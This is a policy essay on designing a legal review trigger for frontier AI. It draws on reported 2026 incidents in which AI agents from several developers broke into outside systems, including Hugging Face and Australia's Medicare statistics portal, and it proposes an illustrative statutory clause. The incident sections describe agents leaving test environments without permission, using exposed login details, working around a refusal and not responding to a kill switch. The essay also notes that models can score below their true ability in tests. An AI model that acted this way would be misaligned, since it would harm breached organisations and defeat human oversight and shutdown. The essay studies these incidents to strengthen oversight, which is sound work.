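| FRONTIER Act (bill) | IVO's referral of an imminent catastrophic risk, within 72 hours | Nothing express; the Secretary "may" issue an order | None |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | None needed | Assess the risks and report to Congress | Every ten years |
| United Kingdom | No statutory warning about frontier AI | Nothing | None |

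## How could a review trigger for frontier AI be designed?

In 2026, AI models from at least three companies broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests or internal research. The breaches are similar enough to count together, so they are a fair test of a review trigger based on the number of incidents.

### The breaches of 2026

| Target | Developer of the model | When it happened | When the public found out |
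|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations | Anthropic | During tests dating back to April | 30 July |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | 19 June | 24 September |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | 11–13 July | 16 July, though OpenAI's role came out on 21 July |
| Systems outside the company | Meta | During testing before release | By 26 August |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it blamed an autonomous AI agent and said it had informed law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test of their hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from the weekend of the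 attack. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and its agents had also entered OpenAI's own internal systems.

Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic announced this on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency.

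The Medicare breach took much longer to come out. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from e-mails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after looking back through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there opened the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the e-mail.

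Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about the breach on 24 September, Australian time, 97 days after it happened (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the government took 14 more to announce it.

Australia opened a review the same day. According to its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) was to examine reporting duties, escalation within government and whether existing penalties were adequate. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In effect, a formal report was the trigger for a police investigation, and the agency that knew about the breach never filed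 one.

Britain's minister for AI told Parliament on 12 October that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and that ministers were considering how organisations could identify and report near misses (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). In the United States, Congress was working on a proposal to require kill switches, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

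### Warnings from public bodies

Officials had received warnings before any of these breaches became public. By late May the Australian government had told its agencies, in the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, that frontier AI increased the danger from known weaknesses and old systems. In June, Cyber Daily reported similar advice from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The Medicare portal was an old system of this kind. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the responsible minister did not ask for its data to be moved to a better-protected site until after the breach.

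Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had published test results which, as OpenAI acknowledged in July, showed models becoming better at long and complex cyber operations. On 29 November the institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

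Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs the day after it was written. He said he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027, but accepted that the world could not wait until then to act. No statute required him to respond, and his response was unusually quick and public for an expert warning.

### Trying out a three-incident rule

Suppose a law in force throughout 2026 had required a named official to publish a review within 45 days if three similar incidents occurred within 180 days, whether at one developer or several. Incidents would count as similar if a model entered an outside computer system without permission. The result would depend on what counted as one incident and which date the official used.

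| How the official counts | Third incident | Review due | What governments had done by the due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| By date of breach, one incident for each row of the first table | 11 July | 25 August | Australia did not yet know about the Medicare breach |
| By date of disclosure, one incident for each organisation breached | 30 July | 13 September | Services Australia had opened OpenAI's e-mail but not confirmed the weakness |
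| By date of disclosure, one incident for each row | By 26 August | By 10 October | Australia had opened its review, and the EU's scientific panel had met the day before |
| The same, without Meta | 24 September | 8 November | Britain had announced its plans, and Australia was two days from publishing recommendations |

The first version assumes that at least one of Anthropic's breaches took place before July, and that companies notice and report every breach immediately. In fact, the public did not know of any of the breaches on 11 July. A review due on 25 August would have come out a day before OpenAI published its own technical report on Hugging Face, so the official would have needed the power to demand evidence from the company.

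The choice between the second and third versions moves the deadline by up to four weeks. A looser definition triggers the rule sooner. On 28 July OpenAI said that its models had also used exposed login details to enter accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack. If each account counted as a separate incident, a single test would have triggered the rule.

Late reporting weakens the rule in two ways. First, it delays the review, as the 75 days between the first and last deadlines show. A duty to report within 72 hours, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would have prevented some of that delay. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so its report would have been due by 15 August. Without Meta, the review would then have been due on 29 September instead of 8 November. The duty would not have shortened the 54 days it took OpenAI to notice the breach.

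Late reporting can also prevent a review from being triggered. A company with three breaches in one month could announce them 91 days apart. The first and third announcements would be 182 days apart, so a rule that requires three announcements within 180 days would not apply. The law should therefore count breaches by the date they happened, but start the official's deadline when the official receives the last report needed to trigger the review. A company then gains little by spacing out its reports, and the official can't miss the deadline before learning of the breaches.

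Even the earliest of these reviews would have come after the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, so it could only have helped prevent later ones. A rule that required a review after the first breach might have done more. If Anthropic's models entered an outside system in April, and the company had noticed and reported it then, officials could have asked every developer to check its test environments before June, though the developers might not have found their own faults.

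### What researchers and governments have proposed

Most published proposals are about getting information to governments. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. It noted two partial remedies: early-warning systems, and frameworks under which new evidence of a risk triggers specific measures. Ziosi and colleagues start from the same dilemma in their Carnegie Endowment report, and expect incidents like those of 2026 to become more frequent and more serious.

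*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes an early-warning system. Anyone who finds that a model has a dangerous ability would report it to a central coordinator, who would pass the important reports to the agencies able to prepare a defence. The system aims to give defenders as much time as possible. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers warn a software maker privately before they publish a flaw. The Medicare e-mail followed roughly this path, except that it had no coordinator and went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

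Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), draw on reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. They list seven choices in designing such a system, including who reports, whether near misses count, and what happens after a report, which a response trigger would settle.

Other authors want a body that investigates AI incidents as the NTSB investigates air crashes. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed such independent oversight for algorithms in 2016. In 2021 an executive order created a similar US body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. In 2024 the board reported on how intruders had got into Microsoft's e-mail service and found that the company could have prevented the intrusion. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and in January 2025 a new administration dismissed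 its members while they were investigating another intrusion. A board for AI would need the power to compel evidence and a statute of its own.

Investigators also need access to evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, recommends that developers keep activity logs, technical documents and details of the tools an agent could use, and make them available on request. Without the logs, it may be impossible to tell whether an agent misunderstood its task or someone manipulated it.

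Only European law provides for expert alerts, which the scientific panel can send to the AI Office. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of AI companies asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and an independent expert body. They asked companies to protect and listen to people who raise concerns, but did not ask for a government official to be required to respond.

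Capability thresholds are the nearest thing in AI to a bank's capital ratio. A developer or a government tests what a model can do, and a result above a fixed level triggers stronger precautions. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare these with limits on risk itself, such as a maximum acceptable chance of a catastrophe. They find risk limits better in principle but much harder to measure, and recommend using risk limits to set capability thresholds, which would then guide most decisions. Unlike a count of incidents, a capability threshold can require a review before anything goes wrong. But a model can score below its true ability in a test, and a threshold for hacking does not cover a danger that nobody thought to test for.

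Governments have so far concentrated on what companies must do. On 10 November, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of its AI review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date, although the government plans legislation for 2027 and a new regulator. In the UK, Burnham's "guardrails" would also have developers report incidents quickly and accept independent monitoring, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). Neither government has said how fast its own officials would have to respond.

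### Whose warnings should count?

A trigger for frontier AI should at least count reports from developers, who usually know first, and it should also count reports from victims. Hugging Face described an attack by an AI agent five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Under a rule that covered only developers' reports, the attack would not have counted until then. A victim may not know which model was involved, or be able to prove that one was, so the law should let the office accept such a report provisionally and ask developers whether their models were involved.

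The harder choice is whether to count attacks by people who use AI. Burnham said that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A rule that counted those attacks would trigger reviews continually and direct officials' attention to crime in general. Limiting the count to incidents in which a model acts without its developer's permission keeps the number small and focuses the review on a question developers can answer.

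The harm threshold matters just as much. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government act only against risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion of damage. That may be a sensible limit for an order blocking a model, but it would be far too high for a review, because none of the breaches in the first table came close to it. Australian ministers were right that the Medicare breach had minor effects, but it was valuable as evidence that an agent would work around a refusal.

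### How independent are three breaches?

By late November, AISI, the Bank of England and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had all publicly warned about the dangers of frontier AI. An official counting those warnings would first have to check whether they relied on the same tests.

Breaches are different because one can't copy another, although several can have the same cause. OpenAI's models carried out two of the breaches in the first table. If both resulted from one weakness in how the company supervises its agents, they are good evidence about OpenAI but poor evidence about the rest of the industry. Breaches at three companies with separate staff and tests would suggest a wider problem, perhaps that developers trust test environments their models have outgrown. A shared cause is therefore a reason to hold the review, and reviewers should make it one of the first things they look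 for.

### When should one warning be enough?

The model clause below makes the usual exception for a single report whose facts point to possible deaths or irreversible serious harm. One report is also enough if a developer finds that it can't stop an AI model, because the cause is worth investigating without waiting for two more cases. Tom's Hardware reports that an OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch in 2026 and that people had to intervene by hand.

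A formal warning from the government's own experts should also trigger a review. The AISI letter described no incident, so a rule limited to incidents would not have covered it. If AISI's advice started the same 45-day period, the British government would have to publish an answer by 13 January 2027, ten months before the summit at which Burnham hopes to sign his compact. AISI might become more hesitant to send such letters if each one set a deadline for a minister. Because it is part of a government department, a minister could also discourage a letter before it was written. A statutory right to publish would reduce that pressure but not remove it.

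### Who reviews, and what do they publish?

In Britain, AISI is the natural reviewer because it has the best technical staff. But it depends on the goodwill of the companies it would review. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks working with developers and the US government to keep AISI's access to unreleased models. A reviewer that could lose its access might soften its criticism, so the law should give the reviewer a right to evidence in any review the trigger requires.

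A public review should also let the reviewer choose which dates to examine. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis. They produced 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company had good reasons to keep the job small enough to finish in a month, but Axios found that warning signs went back weeks further.

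Experts should write the technical findings and a minister should decide how to respond, so that the minister can refuse a recommendation without altering the account of what went wrong. Both the findings and the decisions should be published. Australia published its review's 18 recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the recommendations address the causes.

### An illustrative clause

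The following illustrative clause does not come from any bill. "The Minister" is the named official, "the Institute" is a government testing body such as AISI, and "the Board" is a small independent panel of experts.

1. A breach occurs when a frontier AI model enters a computer system without its owner's permission. Breaches during one test or task count as one.
2. A developer must report a breach to the Minister within 72 hours of having reason to believe that it happened. Anyone else may report one.
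3. A review begins when the Minister receives
   - the last of three reports of similar breaches that happened within 180 days, at one developer or several;
   - a report, with supporting facts, of a model that its developer could not stop, or of a danger of death or irreversible serious harm; or
   - written advice from the Institute that safety measures for frontier models may be inadequate.
4. The Institute conducts the review, or the Board does if the Institute gave the warning. The reviewer may require any developer to provide records and make staff available.
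5. Within 45 days the Minister must publish the reviewer's findings and a reasoned decision on each recommendation. The findings must cover whether the breaches share a cause and whether the reports rest on separate evidence. The Minister may extend the period once, by 30 days, by publishing the reason.
6. The Minister may leave secret details out of the published version but must send the full text to a committee of the legislature.
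7. If the Minister misses the deadline, the Board takes over the review. Until it reports, and for no more than 60 days, developers may run tests of the kind that led to the breaches only on systems with no connection to outside networks.
8. Further reports of similar breaches join a review that is already open.
9. A developer that reports on time pays no penalty under this Act for the breach itself.

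If Anthropic's three breaches happened in separate tests, this clause would have required a review by 13 September, however long OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach.

Subsection 7 sets a deliberately mild default outcome. Withdrawing a released model because a minister missed a deadline would punish users who had done nothing wrong. The subsection instead restricts one kind of test, which slows a developer somewhat and gives it a reason to help the review finish. Developers run such tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, so restricting them could backfire. The subsection therefore allows testing to continue on isolated systems and ends the restriction after 60 days. A careful developer might still reasonably object to changing its tests because of three breaches at its rivals.

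### Fast change

Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its use in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. A 45-day review is too slow for that kind of emergency, so a government needs separate powers to respond. The review can deal with slower matters, such as how developers isolate their tests and who checks the logs. It should concentrate on those practices because the model involved may no longer be in use. OpenAI, for example, had deactivated its unreleased Hugging Face model by late July.

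The clause's threshold would also become outdated. Three breaches in 180 days was a notable total in 2026, but if breaches happened every six days, the third would come within about two weeks of the first, long before anyone had finished a review. Subsection 8 prevents duplicate reviews, but a permanently open review would soon become routine. The legislature could let the Minister raise the threshold by regulation after publishing the reasons, with an expiry date so that keeping the higher threshold would require a new justification.

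### Evidence that only developers hold

On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the detailed account from Hugging Face, the victim, with the brief one from OpenAI, the developer. OpenAI published a 37-page report four weeks later. Hugging Face could describe what the intruder did on its servers, but only OpenAI could explain what its models had been told to do and how they had left their test environment.

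A power to demand records is only a partial remedy, because a developer may have kept few logs or may never have searched them for breaches to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search its old runs. The clause would be stronger if it also required developers to keep logs for a fixed period and search them after any serious breach, though searching billions of runs is expensive and smaller developers might struggle to afford it.

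### Disputed forecasts

Count triggers avoid most arguments about the future of AI, since people who disagree about superintelligence can agree that a model entered a government website. But the third condition in the clause reopens those arguments, because AISI was warning about what might happen "on the current course", and critics could reply that the course will change.

The Minister does not have to settle that argument in 45 days. A useful review of a forecast would say how likely the experts think the danger is, what evidence they rely on, and which results over the next year would make them more or less worried. For example, AISI's letter said that models building their own successors without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", and the review could name the measurements behind that claim. A later official could then compare the forecast with what happened.

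### Secrecy

Publishing a full account of a breach can help the next attacker, reveal developers' trade secrets, or break the confidentiality terms on which AISI sees models before their release. Subsection 6 therefore divides the material between the public and the committee. The published version could give the dates, the kind of system, the cause in general terms and the minister's decision, while the committee reads the rest.

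A minister could mark findings as secret just because they are embarrassing. The committee would see what was missing, but it might not be allowed to say so. Hugging Face published within days of the attack, which suggests that a good deal can be made public once the victim has repaired the damage.

### Would scrutiny mean fewer reports?

The most serious objection is probably that a developer that knows its report could bring the count to three and trigger a review has a reason to classify a breach as something else, or to search its logs less thoroughly. If reports are counted across the whole industry, this incentive is stronger for whichever company would report third, because the public may blame it for the review.

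Aviation has had some success with the opposite incentive. American pilots can generally avoid a penalty from the FAA for unintentional mistakes if they report them within ten days to a system that NASA runs. Australia expects to give some protection to companies that report on time, and subsection 9 does the same. But protection from penalties doesn't protect a company's reputation or share price. Reports from victims are the better safeguard, since a developer that conceals a breach risks the victim reporting it first. They work poorly when the victim doesn't notice the breach, as Services Australia didn't for almost three months.

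### Too few experts

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. If a review occupied ten specialists for 45 days, it would take up at most a tenth of AISI's technical staff. If the American centre has as many specialists per dollar as AISI, it has about 13, and the same review would occupy most of them.

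The people who carry out reviews would otherwise be testing new models. In October AISI's scientists were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and a compulsory review of the July breach might have delayed that work. Countries could share reviews, since the same few developers supply every country. If Britain had published a good account of the Hugging Face breach, Australia's officials could have adopted its findings and spent their time on Services Australia's inbox. A law could let the Minister rely on another country's review if it covers the same questions.

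### The case for leaving the response to officials

Events in 2026 give some support to the case for trusting officials' judgment instead. Australia had no deadline for its review, yet it published recommendations 47 days after opening it, two days more than the illustrative rule allows. The terms of reference covered the government's own failings as well as OpenAI's, which is probably broader than a statute would have required. Burnham answered AISI in a day. Some developers also acted without an order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the end of November that the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to improve its safety.

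But these were prominent cases. A prime minister announced the Medicare breach in New York after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive. When OpenAI's models entered accounts at four services in July, the owners of those services got a notice from the company. A trigger would help people in their position more than it would in the prominent cases. It would also matter more under a government that sees no need for guardrails, although the most likely result there would be a review that happens on time and finds nothing wrong. Outside experts could at least challenge the review's reasons.

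Leaving the response to officials' discretion worked worst at the start, before anyone senior knew about the breach. The company responsible warned Services Australia, but the warning took nine days to reach the people who could order a review. A rule could have required any report of a breach by an AI model to reach a named official within 24 hours. This would have taken very little expert time and left the rest of the response to the official's judgment, and Albanese's office could have known by 11 September.
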